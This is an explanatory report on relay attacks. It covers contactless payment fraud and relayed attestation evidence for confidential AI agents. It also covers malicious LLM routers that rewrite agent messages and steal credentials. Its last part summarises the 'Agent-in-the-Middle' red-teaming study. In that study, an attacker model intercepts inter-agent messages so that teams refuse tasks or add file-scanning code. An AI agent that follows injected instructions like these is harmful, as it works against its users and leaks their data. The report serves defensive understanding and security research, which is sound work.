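PURE requires no changes at the banks, and a terminal that already has an ultra-wideband radio needs only new software. But PURE is designed for phones and similar devices rather than plastic cards. If either side lacks the radio, the payment falls back to the existing protocol without PURE's protection. So shops would have to accept unprotected payments for as long as they accept ordinary cards.

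### What is in use in late 2026

Relay protection has reached specifications and test laboratories, but there is little sign of it in shops. Mastercard's specification had included RRP for nine years when Hofmeier and colleagues found no sign of it in use.

The main way for timing checks to reach shops is kernel 8. A kernel is the part of a terminal's software that runs one version of the contactless protocol, and a shop that takes several card brands needs several kernels. EMVCo, the consortium that maintains the EMV standard, published kernel 8 in October 2022. *When Less is More, the EMVCo C-8 Contactless Kernel* (Cole, 2023) explains that merchants hope eventually to certify one kernel for all the global brands. EMVCo lists mitigation of relay attacks among kernel 8's features, and the kernel includes an optional relay resistance protocol.

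Terminal makers have been able to get kernel 8 products tested since October 2024. Fime (2024), a testing company, announced what it called the industry's first such service, and EMVCo (2024) set out an approval process that requires an accredited laboratory to test each product. Even on an approved terminal, the relay check runs only if the card supports the protocol and a bank or shop has switched the check on. The older kernels will not disappear soon either, as EMVCo was circulating a new draft of Mastercard's kernel in mid-2026.

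The radio standard, ISO 14443, is also changing. *ISO-based Relay-Protected Contactless Payments*, a page by the researchers behind L1RP, reports that Mastercard and EMVCo accepted their solution and that work began on adding it to the standard. *ISO/IEC Standardisation work* says the project began in 2022 and that the standard had partly adopted the protection three years later. In May 2026, ISO (2026) released the final draft of an amendment called "Relay attack protection mechanisms", which was still awaiting formal approval in June.

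This amendment belongs to part 4 of the standard, which governs how devices transmit data once they have connected. L1RP's timed exchange was designed for part 3, which covers the first contact between card and reader, but ISO dropped the amendment to that part in October 2024. Using part 4 instead may make the timing less precise. When Radu and colleagues timed a part 4 command on an ordinary Mastercard, it took about 3.2 milliseconds with a spread of 287 microseconds, long enough for a signal to travel 43 kilometres and back. That command involves more processing than a purpose-built timed exchange should need, so the final mechanism could be considerably more precise.

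None of these documents shows that a bank has issued cards with working relay protection. Relay fraud continues. In October 2026, *Dutch Police Arrest Two Over NFC Relay Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported thefts of more than $400,000.

### What unlocking a phone adds

Even a perfect distance measurement shows only that the card is near the terminal. Coppola and colleagues note that a criminal with his own registered terminal doesn't need a relay, since he can hold the terminal against the victim's pocket. They leave this case aside because the payment would lead investigators to his account.

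A dishonest terminal could also falsify the measurement, because the terminal does the timing and the bank has to trust its report that the card replied in time. In *Security Analysis and Implementation of Relay-Resistant Contactless Payments*, Boureanu, Chothia and colleagues describe ordinary distance bounding as trivially broken when the terminal is dishonest. They propose giving the terminal a hardware component that certifies the timing, so that the terminal's owner can't skip or fake it.

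Unlocking a phone provides evidence that measuring distance can't. A phone that requires unlocking for payment is safe from the simple pickpocketing relay even if the terminal doesn't time the reply. But Apple's transit mode doesn't require unlocking, and Hofmeier and colleagues report that Google Pay also allows small payments without it.

Requiring customers to unlock their phones doesn't stop a relay through a fake terminal, like the one in the restaurant where Alice paid for lunch. If a customer there unlocks her phone to pay, the jeweller's terminal receives valid proof that she unlocked it. Coppola and colleagues consider phones especially vulnerable to this fraud. Payment systems generally accept unlocking in place of a PIN, so the thief can charge up to the card's daily or monthly limit. Fake terminals are also easier to make now that an ordinary phone can take card payments.

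Distance bounding would catch this relay because the jeweller's terminal would detect that the customer's phone was too far away. Unlocking shows that somebody able to unlock the phone meant to use it, and distance bounding adds evidence that the phone is at the terminal charging it. Even with both checks, the customer can't be sure how much she is paying, because a merchant could alter a genuine terminal to display one price and charge another. Hofmeier and colleagues think this attack is unattractive because the merchant's bank knows who he is.

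## Relay fraud against cardholders since 2024

In March 2024, Czech police arrested a 22-year-old man in Prague, where someone had been withdrawing money from cash machines without a card. He was carrying the equivalent of more than €6,000, and heise online's *NFC malware empties Czech bank accounts* reports that the money came from his last three victims alone.

The security company ESET (2024) investigated the malware behind this kind of theft and named it NGate. ESET had not previously seen criminals use an Android program to relay card data. The thieves didn't need to be near their victims, who had installed an app from a link in a text message about a tax return and then believed they were dealing with their bank about a compromised phone. The app prompted them to enter the card's PIN and hold the card against the phone. A criminal at a cash machine held a second phone, which imitated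 the card.

The group had been impersonating Czech banks since November 2023, but ESET first saw the relay program in March 2024. Kaspersky (2026), another security company, dates the first reported attacks to late 2023, so the starting date is uncertain by a few months. The criminals adapted a tool that students at the Technical University of Darmstadt had designed to study NFC traffic.

Other criminals could soon rent the kind of relay tool the Czech group had used. In April 2025, Thailand's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, described a relay service that its sellers promoted on the messaging app Telegram, with versions for particular regions, including Italy. ThaiCERT's *New Android Malware “SuperCard X” Steals Credit Card Data via NFC Relay* (2025) credits the security firm Cleafy with the discovery. That November, *Analysis of NGate malware campaign (NFC relay)* (Ratajczak, 2025) reported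 withdrawals from the accounts of Polish bank customers.

### The cardholder who presents the card herself

ESET warns of a possible attack in which criminals read an unaware owner's card through a bag or wallet in a crowded place, as in the commuter's case, but expects it to yield only small payments. In the Czech, Polish and Dutch cases, criminals instead persuaded owners to hold their cards to a phone.

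Thieves can make more money by persuading victims over the phone than by picking pockets, because they can reach anyone with a phone and don't have to find each victim in person. If they also obtain the PIN, they can spend more than the contactless limit, which a pickpocket without the PIN cannot do.

Group-IB, a security company, described one case in August 2026. A man posing as a bank employee called the victim about a problem with her card and guided her through installing an app labelled with her own name. The app gave him remote control of her phone. He used it to install a relay program, which Group-IB calls WindRelay, and to take out a loan in her name. He then told her to tap her card on the phone and enter her PIN. The call lasted 13 minutes, and card payments began appearing on her account shortly afterwards.

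The Dutch case of October 2026 shows the same method on a larger scale. Politie's *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026), the Dutch police announcement, reports that the fraudsters had used AI to make dozens of audio clips with different voices, banks and stories. A recorded voice warned the victim of suspicious activity on her account and asked her to press 1 if she wasn't responsible for it. After some hold music, a supposed bank employee told her to block her card quickly by downloading an app and holding the card against her phone. An accomplice was already waiting at a cash machine or payment terminal.

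The Dutch banks raised the problem with police in mid-September. Investigators found the group's servers within days and watched them for three weeks, in which they saw about 170 victims lose some €380,000, an average of roughly €2,200 each. Arghire gave the total as more than $400,000. The victims were of all ages, and dozens were in their twenties and thirties. Police arrested two men, aged 23 and 25, on 6 October. They suspect the younger of running the technical side and directing the others, and the older of coordinating.

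A victim of this fraud does nearly everything that a payment system treats as a sign of consent. She is attentive, holds her own card, and in some cases types the right PIN. Alice, in Drimer and Murdoch's restaurant example, at least knew she was paying for something, but the Dutch victims misunderstood what kind of act they were performing. They thought they were blocking a card to keep their money safe.

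Neither a better PIN check nor stronger cryptography would correct that belief, though a timing check at the cash machine could have stopped the withdrawal. The Dutch police tried to address the belief directly by telling the public that a bank never asks customers to download an app, hold a card to a phone or give their PIN.

Some criminals have since reversed the scheme, a variant Kaspersky calls "reverse NFC". The victim installs an app that makes her phone act as the scammer's card. The caller then tells her to deposit money into a "secure account" at a cash machine, which credits the scammer's account. Kaspersky says this now appears to be more common than relaying the victim's card. It is also harder for a bank to detect, because the victim makes the deposit herself. Checking for the cardholder's consent would not protect her, because the cardholder is the scammer.

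### Ghost Tap: relaying a card from the thief's own phone

ThreatFabric's *Ghost Tap* (November 2024) described a different use of relays. Criminals steal a victim's card details and the one-time passcode that her bank sends to confirm a new device. They use these to add her card to Apple Pay or Google Pay on their own phone. They then relay payments from that phone to accomplices in shops, who buy goods that are easy to resell, such as gift cards.

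The owner takes no part in these payments, and her plastic card may stay in a drawer throughout. Unlike in the commuter's case, both phones in the relay belong to the criminals, and the shop is the only honest party to the payment. The criminals deceived the owner earlier, when she gave away the passcode. After that, the phone's face or fingerprint check doesn't protect her, because it is set up to accept the thief's.

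A thief with such a phone could walk into a shop and pay without the relay. ThreatFabric explains that the relay lets him stay away from the shop, possibly in another country, and lets several accomplices spend from one card within a short time. Recorded Future's *Ghost-Tapping and the Chinese Cybercriminal Retail Fraud Ecosystem* (2025) found that mainly Chinese-speaking groups divide the work of collecting card data and laundering the proceeds.

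ThreatFabric suspected that faster networks and the lack of timing checks at terminals had made the method possible. Each purchase can be small enough to attract no attention, and all appear to come from one device. Banks can still look for a card newly added to a phone, or for purchases too far apart for anyone to have travelled between them in the time available.

Group-IB linked at least $355,000 in confirmed relay fraud to a single vendor of payment terminals between November 2024 and August 2025. Because this is a minimum for one vendor, it can't be used to estimate total losses.

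### What the 188% rise counts

The most widely repeated statistic about this crime is that NFC attacks rose by 188% in 2026. Kaspersky published the figure on 25 May 2026. Europa Press ran it in July 2026 under the headline *Los ataques NFC crecen un 188% en 2026*, which leaves out the period the figure covers. Group-IB gives the period and credits Kaspersky.

Kaspersky counted 35,600 attacks that its security software blocked on Android phones from January to April 2026, up from just over 12,300 in the same months of 2025. The count covers several families of malware that use NFC, and users in Russia encountered them most often.

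Kaspersky's figure counts failed attempts on phones with its software installed, so it doesn't measure victims or stolen money. It could also rise because more people installed the software or because the software got better at recognising the malware, and Kaspersky doesn't separate these effects. The near-tripling is still reasonable evidence that criminals were distributing more of the malware.

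Group-IB also cites an ESET figure that attacks rose more than 35-fold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2025. A rise that steep mostly reflects how rare the attacks had been. ThaiCERT's *Android Users Warned of New “NFC Relay” Malware That Fakes Tap-to-Pay Transactions* (2025) reports that the security firm Zimperium had found more than 760 malicious apps since April 2024. But the number of apps can grow without any new group or method appearing, because some of the WindRelay apps carried an individual victim's name.

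### Whether the industry waited too long

By the time the Czech thefts began, the idea behind them was decades old, and so was the remedy.

| Date | Event | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Conway's chess puzzle | Theory |
| 1987 | Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio describe mafia fraud | Theory |
| 1993 | Brands and Chaum publish distance bounding | Proposed fix |
| 2005 | Hancke relays a contactless card | Demonstration |
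| 2007 | Drimer and Murdoch relay a payment at a live shop terminal | Demonstration |
| 2011 | Francis and colleagues build a relay from ordinary phones | Demonstration |
| 2015–2016 | PaySafe, then Mastercard's version of it | Fix designed for payments |
| 2023–2024 | Relay withdrawals in Czechia, then Ghost Tap | Organised crime |
| 2025 | Criminals sell relay fraud as a service | Widespread crime |
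| 2026 | ISO circulates the final draft of a relay amendment | Fix still on its way into the standard |

Critics of the industry can point out that a remedy was published before anyone had relayed a contactless card, and one written for payment cards about eight years before the arrest in Prague. The industry can reply that the banks' relaxed view in 2007 held up for a long time, since the arrest came nearly seventeen years later. Over that period, low limits, fraud detection and refunds kept losses tolerable.

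British figures mostly support the banks. According to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026*, contactless fraud came to £46.8 million in 2025, up 8% from 2024 but only about 8% of the £594.9 million lost to all card fraud. Purchases with stolen card details, mainly online, cost about nine times as much as contactless fraud. Since 2016, card fraud had fallen by about a third relative to card spending. Banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud, and almost all victims of card fraud got their money back. A bank with a limited security budget had good reason to spend it on online fraud first.

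UK Finance doesn't report relay fraud separately. Its contactless figure covers both cards and phones, and includes ordinary card theft. Relayed withdrawals would presumably appear under cash machine fraud, which hardly changed in 2025, at £25.7 million. This suggests that Britain had no large wave of them. However, UK Finance describes cash machine fraud as always requiring the genuine card and PIN, so it isn't clear how a bank would classify a withdrawal made while the customer still had her card. The best-documented relay thefts happened in Czechia, Poland and the Netherlands, and the British figures don't measure losses there.

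Low contactless limits work well against thieves who secretly relay a card from the victim's pocket, which may be why police reports describe so little of this fraud. The limits help much less once a victim has given up her PIN. The Dutch victims' average loss was more than ten times the British average for a case of card fraud, which was £158 in 2025. Fraud on that scale by one group in three weeks is hard to dismiss as an acceptable trade-off for convenience, even if banks refund the losses.

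The limits have also become less strict. The British limit was as low as £10 in 2007, according to Money to the Masses' *£100 limit on contactless card payments scrapped*. Since 19 March 2026 the regulator has let banks with strong fraud controls set their own limits. Banks already required a PIN after a certain number of payments or no more than £300 of spending, as UK Finance explains. Thompsett (2026) therefore slightly overstates the change in arguing that the old cap was itself the fraud control and that banks must now assess the risk of each payment. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2025) notes that customers can still claim refunds for unauthorised payments, and the regulator expected most banks to leave their limits alone. If banks do raise them, relaying payments without a PIN becomes more profitable.

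Waiting is also risky because protection that needs a new card takes years to reach customers, as every card without it has to expire first. British banks have begun issuing cards with longer expiry dates, which would lengthen the delay. UK Finance welcomes the longer dates because banks will post fewer new cards for thieves to intercept.

An earlier start might have reduced relay fraud in the way that UK Finance says chip cards reduced counterfeit card fraud, which fell from £36.9 million in 2016 to £4.7 million in 2025. Criminals now use most counterfeit cards in countries that haven't fully adopted chips. But total card fraud fell by only about 4% over the same period, because online fraud remained high.

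Relay protection would probably have had a similar effect. The Dutch police contrast the new method with an older one in which the fraudster came to the victim's door. Without relays, some criminals would have kept collecting cards in person, which is slower and exposes them to arrest, so fewer people would have lost money this way. But relay protection wouldn't have ended the deception. When the Czech group couldn't relay a victim's card, its fallback was to transfer money out of her account.

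On this evidence, the banks' decision not to hurry in 2007 was defensible. Leaving the protection unused after 2016 is harder to defend, because by then Mastercard had specified it and ordinary phones could carry out the attack.

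## Relay attacks on proof of an AI agent's identity

A user who sends bank statements or private messages to an AI agent usually has to trust whoever owns the computer it runs on, because the owner can read the computer's memory. One way to avoid this is confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts the memory of a protected machine and stops all other software, including the cloud company's, from reading it. Meta uses protected machines for AI features that process WhatsApp messages.

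Before sending any data, the user's software asks the server to prove that it is a protected machine running the expected agent. An attacker's own server can't produce this proof, but the attacker may be able to get it from a genuine machine and pass it on. If so, the user's software accepts the proof and sends the data to the attacker. This is the closest technical match to the card relay, because the genuine machine, like the commuter's card, gives a correct answer that the attacker uses elsewhere.

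### How TLS and attestation work

TLS is the protocol that encrypts web connections. Each connection begins with a handshake, which in simplified form goes like this:

1. The client sends a fresh random number (a nonce) and its half of a Diffie-Hellman key exchange.
2. The server sends its own half. Both sides can now compute the same secret, which an eavesdropper can't.
3. The server sends a certificate containing its public key, and signs the messages so far with the matching private key.
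4. Both sides confirm the handshake and derive the keys that will encrypt the data.

A server's TLS certificate shows that it is entitled to use a certain web address. *Attested Secure Channel Establishment* (Mihalcea, Sardar and colleagues, 2026) points out that TLS establishes trust only in such network identifiers. TLS doesn't show what software the server runs or whether anyone can read its memory.

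Attestation supplies that information. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the protected machine and signs it with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. The client checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the expected one. The signed evidence also has a free field that the software can fill with any value, and the hardware signs that value without interpreting it. Designers use the field to link the evidence to a particular client or connection, and whether a relay succeeds depends largely on what they put there.

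### Evidence before, during or after the handshake

*Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation for Confidential Agentic AI Systems* (Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet, 2026) compares three times at which the machine can sign its evidence. If it signs before the handshake, TLS can stay as it is, but the evidence may be old, and an attacker can replay it. If it signs during the handshake, the evidence can be fresh, and the client can check it before sending any data. Many designers preferred this option, but it is open to relays. If it signs after the handshake, the client requests the evidence over the newly encrypted connection. Sardar and colleagues knew of no attacks on this third option.

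They also distinguish relays from diversion attacks, in which an attacker redirects a client's connection from the intended server to a compromised machine. Press reports often treat the two as the same. The researchers started with a version of the protocol that already prevented diversion and found that relays still worked.

AI agents were the motivating example for this research, but the flaw can affect any service that proves itself in this way.

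### Seven values that failed to stop a relay

The researchers tested seven ways of filling the free field during the handshake. They used ProVerif, a program that analyses a mathematical model of a protocol. The attacker in such a model can read, redirect and combine messages but can't break the encryption itself. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026), in *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, list the seven and who uses them:

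| What the field contains | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| The client's nonce from the TLS handshake | Meta's original design |
| A separate nonce that the client creates for attestation | No product listed |
| The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's opening message | No product listed |
| The server's public key | No product listed |
| Attestation nonce and early exporter | No product listed |
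| Attestation nonce and public key | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, an industry consortium's project, Meta's updated design |
| Attestation nonce, public key and early exporter | An early proposal for an internet standard |

All seven allowed relays, though not all under the same conditions. An attacker can forward a nonce to a genuine machine, as the thieves forwarded the terminal's random number to the commuter's card. The early exporter depends only on the client's opening message, so it contains no secret that the two ends share. A public key is harder to get around because the attacker also needs the matching private key.

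To state what a good binding would achieve, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026), in *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, use a condition that amounts to this:

Client(ev, x) and Server(ev, y) ⟹ x = y

If the client associates a piece of evidence, ev, with a secret x, and the server associates the same evidence with a secret y, then x and y must be equal. A relay breaks this condition because the attacker has one connection to the client and another to the genuine machine, with a different secret for each. The researchers define three levels of binding, depending on which secret has to match:

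- **Level 1** is the shared secret from the key exchange.
- **Level 2** is the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message.
- **Level 3** is the key that encrypts the data the client sends afterwards.

Each level implies the ones below it. The products the researchers analysed did not reach even level 1. The researchers designed a stronger version that reaches level 2 by changing what the server signs in the handshake. They believe that attestation during the handshake can't reach level 3, because the machine has to produce its evidence before the level 3 key exists. They don't consider level 2 enough, because the level 3 key is the one that protects the user's data in transit.

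### The private key the attacker needs

Cocos AI, a confidential computing system for AI, shows what the attack requires. Its client creates a 64-byte nonce for every connection, and the agent's machine creates a new pair of keys. The machine then fills the free field with

SHA3-512(public key ‖ nonce)

where SHA3-512 is a function that condenses its input into a short fingerprint, and ‖ means that one value follows the other. The nonce shows that the evidence is new, and the public key shows whose signature the client should expect.

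An attacker between the client and the genuine machine forwards the client's nonce to the machine and receives valid evidence in return. He also needs the machine's new private key. With it, he can run his own key exchange with the client, sign it with the stolen key and present the genuine evidence. The client finds a valid hardware signature, the right software, its own nonce and a matching public key. It then encrypts its data with keys that the attacker also holds.

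NIST's *CVE-2026-33697 Detail*, the US government's record of the flaw in Cocos AI, lists physical access to the server, side channels (indirect clues such as timing or power use) and attacks on the processor as ways to extract the key. Sardar and colleagues add that an attacker might be able to predict the key instead of stealing it. Some AMD Zen 5 processors could report success while returning poor random numbers, which software might then use to create keys. The researchers don't say that this happened in any attested connection.

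In *TLS and TEEs*, Cocos AI engineers Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina accept the analysis but defend part of their design. They concede that nothing cryptographic ties the evidence to the TLS session, but argue that the protocol is secure as long as the private key stays inside the protected machine. An attacker has to both break the machine's memory protection and intercept the connection, then repeat this for each connection because every one has a new key. OSV's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) reflects some of this difficulty, rating the attack's complexity as high and listing local access as a requirement.

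It also helps their case that somebody who can read a protected machine's memory may be able to read the user's data there too, without relaying anything. The relay matters most when the attacker can obtain a key but not the rest of the memory, for example because the key was predictable or another system supplied it to the machine.

But the assumption that keys never leak has become harder to rely on. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) describes attacks disclosed in 2025 that extract secrets through a device fitted between a server's memory modules and their slots. These attacks need physical access, but Mior, an attack on AMD's protected machines, needs only software. According to XCA's *Mior* (2026), the attack lets the software a cloud company uses to run customers' machines read and change those machines' protected memory, or forge valid evidence. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall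 Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covered it in November alongside a second attack that exposes data.

Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, objects to headlines saying that confidential computing is broken. He argues that the relayed evidence is genuine and that the flaw is in one way of connecting it to TLS. He works for Anjuna, which sells an alternative, but the research supports him on this point. Mior, however, attacks the hardware protection that Van Lare describes as intact.

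Sardar and colleagues overstate the weakness of attested TLS when they compare severity scores. They conclude that it is one of the weakest links in confidential computing because CVE-2026-33697, the relay against Cocos AI, scores 7.5 out of 10, while several recent attacks on the hardware score between 2.5 and 5.9. But the relay requires a stolen key, and an attack on the hardware is one way to steal it. The relay's higher score doesn't mean that the key is easy to steal.

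### How the affected companies responded

The researchers first reported the flaw in October 2025, and Cocos AI acknowledged it publicly in February 2026. CVE-2026-33697 followed on 26 March, covering versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2, with no patch or complete workaround available. The engineers planned to adopt the researchers' level 2 design first and look into post-handshake attestation later. In August, Cocos AI published two more flaws, both critical. One let its client accept evidence from AMD machines with nothing in the free field. Like the card issuers that accepted transaction counters out of order, the client didn't check a protection it had available.

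Privasys acknowledged the problem in July 2026. On 4 September it retired handshake attestation in two of its software libraries and moved to attestation after the handshake. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-108269* (2026), an entry in the security company's threat database dated 9 October, describes a critical flaw in versions of Privasys's client software before 0.5.0.

Edgeless Systems published a relay advisory for Contrast on 29 July. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast vulnerable in September. Later that month, OffSeq's *Contrast before 1.16.0 is susceptible to remote attestation relay attacks* (2026) listed versions before 1.16.0 as affected, which suggests version 1.16.0 contains a fix.

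A defence against replay can fail to stop a relay attack, as Meta's case shows. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an attacker who compromises one protected machine, steals its evidence and keeps presenting it from a fake server. Meta responded by putting the client's TLS nonce into all evidence, so old evidence no longer matches a new connection. But a relay obtains new evidence containing the right nonce. Miladinovic and colleagues note that the audit missed this attack and that the auditors had not used formal methods such as ProVerif.

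Meta's updated design adds the server's public key, so an attacker now needs the private key too. This is an improvement, but Sardar and colleagues still counted the design as vulnerable in September. Their timeline of company acknowledgements lists none from Meta.

In July, the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, also archived its vulnerable project, and a proposed internet standard was withdrawn a day later. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that the working group responsible for attestation standards is adding formal verification to its work.

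### Tying the evidence to a secret of the connection

The remedy is to finish the TLS handshake first and then put a secret from that connection into the evidence. Sardar (2026), in *Relay Attacks in Intra-handshake Attestation and Proposed Solution in Post-handshake Attestation*, describes how:

1. The client and server complete an ordinary handshake.
2. The client sends an attestation nonce over the encrypted connection.
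3. Both sides use a standard TLS function, the exporter, to derive a new value from the nonce and the connection's secrets.
4. The server's machine combines this value with its public key, puts the result in the free field and returns the signed evidence.
5. The client computes the same result from its own side and compares the two.

In Sardar's notation, the field contains

Hash(pubEK ‖ EKM)

where pubEK is the public key and EKM is the value from the exporter. A relay attacker has two connections, so he gets two different values of EKM. The genuine machine signs the one from its connection to him, but the client expects the one from its own. Stealing the machine's private key doesn't make them match. The attacker would have to alter the software in the machine or forge the evidence, and an attack like Mior might let him do that.

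Visa's relay proposal also tied a payment to one connection, but it used an identifier that a modified phone could copy. An exporter value never travels over the network, so an attacker can't copy it that way.

The main drawback is that the connection opens before the client knows what is at the other end. Miladinovic and colleagues point out that the first data could flow before attestation is complete. The client can avoid this by waiting. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents software that enforces the wait by holding back the client's outgoing traffic until it has verified that the server's half of the current key exchange came from inside the protected machine. The software works with existing applications unchanged, and for small requests it took 57% to 66% less time than an existing method that puts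 one encrypted connection inside another.

Sardar also argues that a client usually has to repeat attestation during a long connection, because a machine's state can change. The system therefore needs attestation after the handshake anyway, and also doing it during the handshake only adds complexity. He is promoting his own design, and the absence of known attacks on it is weaker evidence than a proof, but the argument is sound for agents that stay connected for hours.

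Van Lare recommends a different order, in which the owner checks each protected machine before giving it the secret it uses to authenticate its connections. An impostor that has not passed the check does not receive the secret. However, this again relies on a secret staying inside the machine. Gu and colleagues show that when evidence establishes trust in a reusable key, a thief who copies the key can set up a false endpoint on ordinary equipment and pass each request to the real service. The user gets the right answers and has no reason to suspect anything.

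### Why distance says nothing about an agent

Distance bounding would not help the client, because a legitimate agent, unlike a payment card, does not have to be nearby. It may run in a data centre 3,000 kilometres away, and a round trip over that distance takes 20 milliseconds even at the speed of light. The client has no reason to prefer a closer server, and an attacker could rent one nearby.

Connection binding would not have protected the commuter either. Suppose her card and the shop's terminal had set up an encrypted connection, and the card had included the connection's secret in its signature. The thieves could have forwarded the encrypted messages without reading them. The card and the terminal would still have had the same secret, so the terminal would have accepted the signature and charged the commuter.

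An attacker can steal from a cardholder just by forwarding messages, but someone who only forwards encrypted messages between a client and an agent does what every internet router does. To read or change the data, the attacker has to end the client's connection at his own machine and open another to the agent, which connection binding detects. Coppola and colleagues' PURE system for phone payments uses both methods.

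A machine's location can still matter to an agent's user, because an attacker could buy a genuine protected machine, run the expected software on it and extract the data with physical tools. The evidence would be valid and would match the connection, because the client would be connected to that machine. Sakurai proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for the unique identifier of the machine's processor, so that the client can check that the machine belongs to, say, a known cloud company with guarded buildings. The check added about 5 milliseconds in tests. It relies on the organisation to guard the machine and doesn't measure where the machine is.

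### What a genuine machine does not establish

Attestation can confirm which software an agent is running without showing that the software's inputs are trustworthy. *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) explains that a malicious program can call genuine protected software and feed it false inputs without invalidating that software's attestation. Similarly, a shopping agent that has read a merchant's hidden instruction is still running the software the client expects, so its attestation evidence would pass every check.

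Sardar and colleagues make a broader version of this point about agents that communicate through the Agent2Agent protocol. They write that evidence about an agent's technical state "should not be equated with governability". The other party also needs to know whether the agent's authority and permissions fit the interaction, who is responsible for what it does, and whether anyone can still step in. For example, a client can verify that it has reached the right machine and that nobody is reading the connection without knowing whether the user allowed the agent to spend her money.

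## Interception and alteration of messages between agents

Checking the identity of the machine at the other end of a connection protects only that connection, and an agent can use several to make a single purchase. Suppose a restaurant manager asks her agent to buy 20 kilograms of flour for no more than $30. The agent runs on her laptop and uses a language model in a data centre. Her agent asks another company's purchasing agent to find a supplier, then orders from a mill's online shop.

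### Who handles one request

| Step | Who else can read the message | What a change could do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent sends the manager's request to the model | A router that offers many models through one address | Raise the $30 limit |
| The model replies with the next action | The same router | Substitute a different action |
| The agent asks the purchasing agent for offers | A gateway between the two companies | Change the quantity or delivery address |
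| The purchasing agent passes on the mill's offer | The purchasing agent itself, and any gateway | Hide a cheaper offer |
| The agent places the order | A service that handles the checkout | Change the price or the payee |

An outsider who taps the network sees only encrypted data if every connection uses TLS. But someone chose to send the messages through the parties in the middle column, often for good reasons. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) explain in *What the Middleman Delivers* that people use routers because they can be cheaper, accept more convenient payment methods or offer models unavailable in their region.

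A router has one TLS connection to the agent and another to the company that runs the model. It decrypts what arrives on one and re-encrypts it for the other, so it holds the prompt, the response and the details of every tool call in plaintext. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) describes this as the router's intended behaviour, since it has to select a provider, attach that provider's credential and record usage. The check that exposes relayed attestation evidence wouldn't help, because the agent meant to connect to the router.

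Hop-by-hop protection encrypts each connection separately. End-to-end protection covers the message itself, so the final recipient can check it however many intermediaries have handled it. AG2's *card signing*, a guide for agent developers, points out that a signature on an Agent Card remains valid after the card has been stored or passed through a registry. A signature doesn't hide the contents, so keeping them secret also requires end-to-end encryption.

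### What routers do with the traffic

A router that forwards messages unchanged is doing its job, unlike the thieves in a card relay, but it can still copy the passwords and keys in them. In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. Nine, one of them paid, rewrote messages to insert malicious code. Seventeen used bait credentials for Amazon's cloud service that the researchers had sent through them, and one emptied a cryptocurrency wallet the researchers had set up.

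Some of the rewriting was hard to detect. According to Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer*, one router behaved normally for the first 50 requests, and another targeted only sessions in which the agent ran commands without asking its user. A request can also pass through several routers. The user normally chooses only the first and can't see the others, any of which could change the message.

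In November 2026, Wu and colleagues tested 20 services offering GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 and confirmed no malicious insertions in 3,332 responses. But four services returned tool calls even though the request had switched tools off. The researchers couldn't tell whether the service had removed that instruction or a different model had failed to follow it. Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens (the units of text that determine the price) than the official service did for identical requests.

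The two studies sampled different parts of the market. Liu and colleagues bought access on online marketplaces such as Taobao and collected free routers from public communities. Wu and colleagues included only routers with public prices, an English interface and payment by card or PayPal. Because Wu and colleagues sent harmless, self-contained requests and didn't run any tools, they could have missed a router that acts maliciously only in unattended sessions. Neither study gives a reliable estimate of the share of all routers that are malicious, but Liu and colleagues show that malicious ones are in use.

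There is less evidence of harm to real users. OECD's *Malicious AI Routers Enable Cryptocurrency and Credential Theft* (2026) describes a real theft, but of the researchers' own cryptocurrency. Help Net Security reports a more serious case from March 2026, in which attackers got malicious code into LiteLLM, a widely used routing program. The code had access to every request and response on affected systems, but the article doesn't mention any particular message that the attackers changed.

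None of these accounts documents a theft through altered messages between two companies' agents. There may have been few such systems to attack. *Security Threat Modeling for Emerging AI-Agent Protocols* (Anbiaee, Rabbani and colleagues, 2026) based its risk ratings on the protocols' designs because public deployments were still limited.

### The Agent-in-the-Middle experiments

*Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks* (He, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports laboratory tests of an attack called "Agent-in-the-Middle", in which the attacker can read and change the messages going to one agent in a team. The attacker knows the team's task but not how the team is organised or which models it uses, and can't alter the agents themselves or any other messages. A language model writes the false instructions and adjusts them after each exchange.

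The researchers built teams with AutoGen and Camel, two toolkits for connecting agents, and mostly used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The teams answered multiple-choice questions in biology and physics or wrote short programs. In some tests the attacker tried to make the team refuse the task. In others the attacker wanted a specific result, either an answer shifted by four letters or a program with an extra function that scanned the names of the user's files. The ranges below cover both toolkits and four ways of connecting the agents.

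| Attacker's goal | Multiple-choice questions | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| A specific false result | 40.7–93.1% | 73.1–98.5% |
| Refusal | 70.8–99.3% | 63.8–95.8% |

Adding the extra function succeeded more often than changing the answer, probably because the program still did its original job and the other agents had less reason to object. Changing an answer worked best when the agents formed a chain, with each receiving messages only from the one before. When agents discussed the question, honest ones could challenge the false answer. The flour order passes along a chain, so nobody would be in a position to object to a changed quantity.

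He and colleagues also attacked two systems that write software with teams of agents. The attack on MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain, succeeded at least 75.7% of the time whichever agent they targeted. The attack on ChatDev succeeded 45–69% of the time through the agents playing the technology officer and the programmer, but never through those playing the chief executive and the product officer. The researchers attribute ChatDev's resistance to the fixed goal and output of each phase, which left less room for a false instruction.

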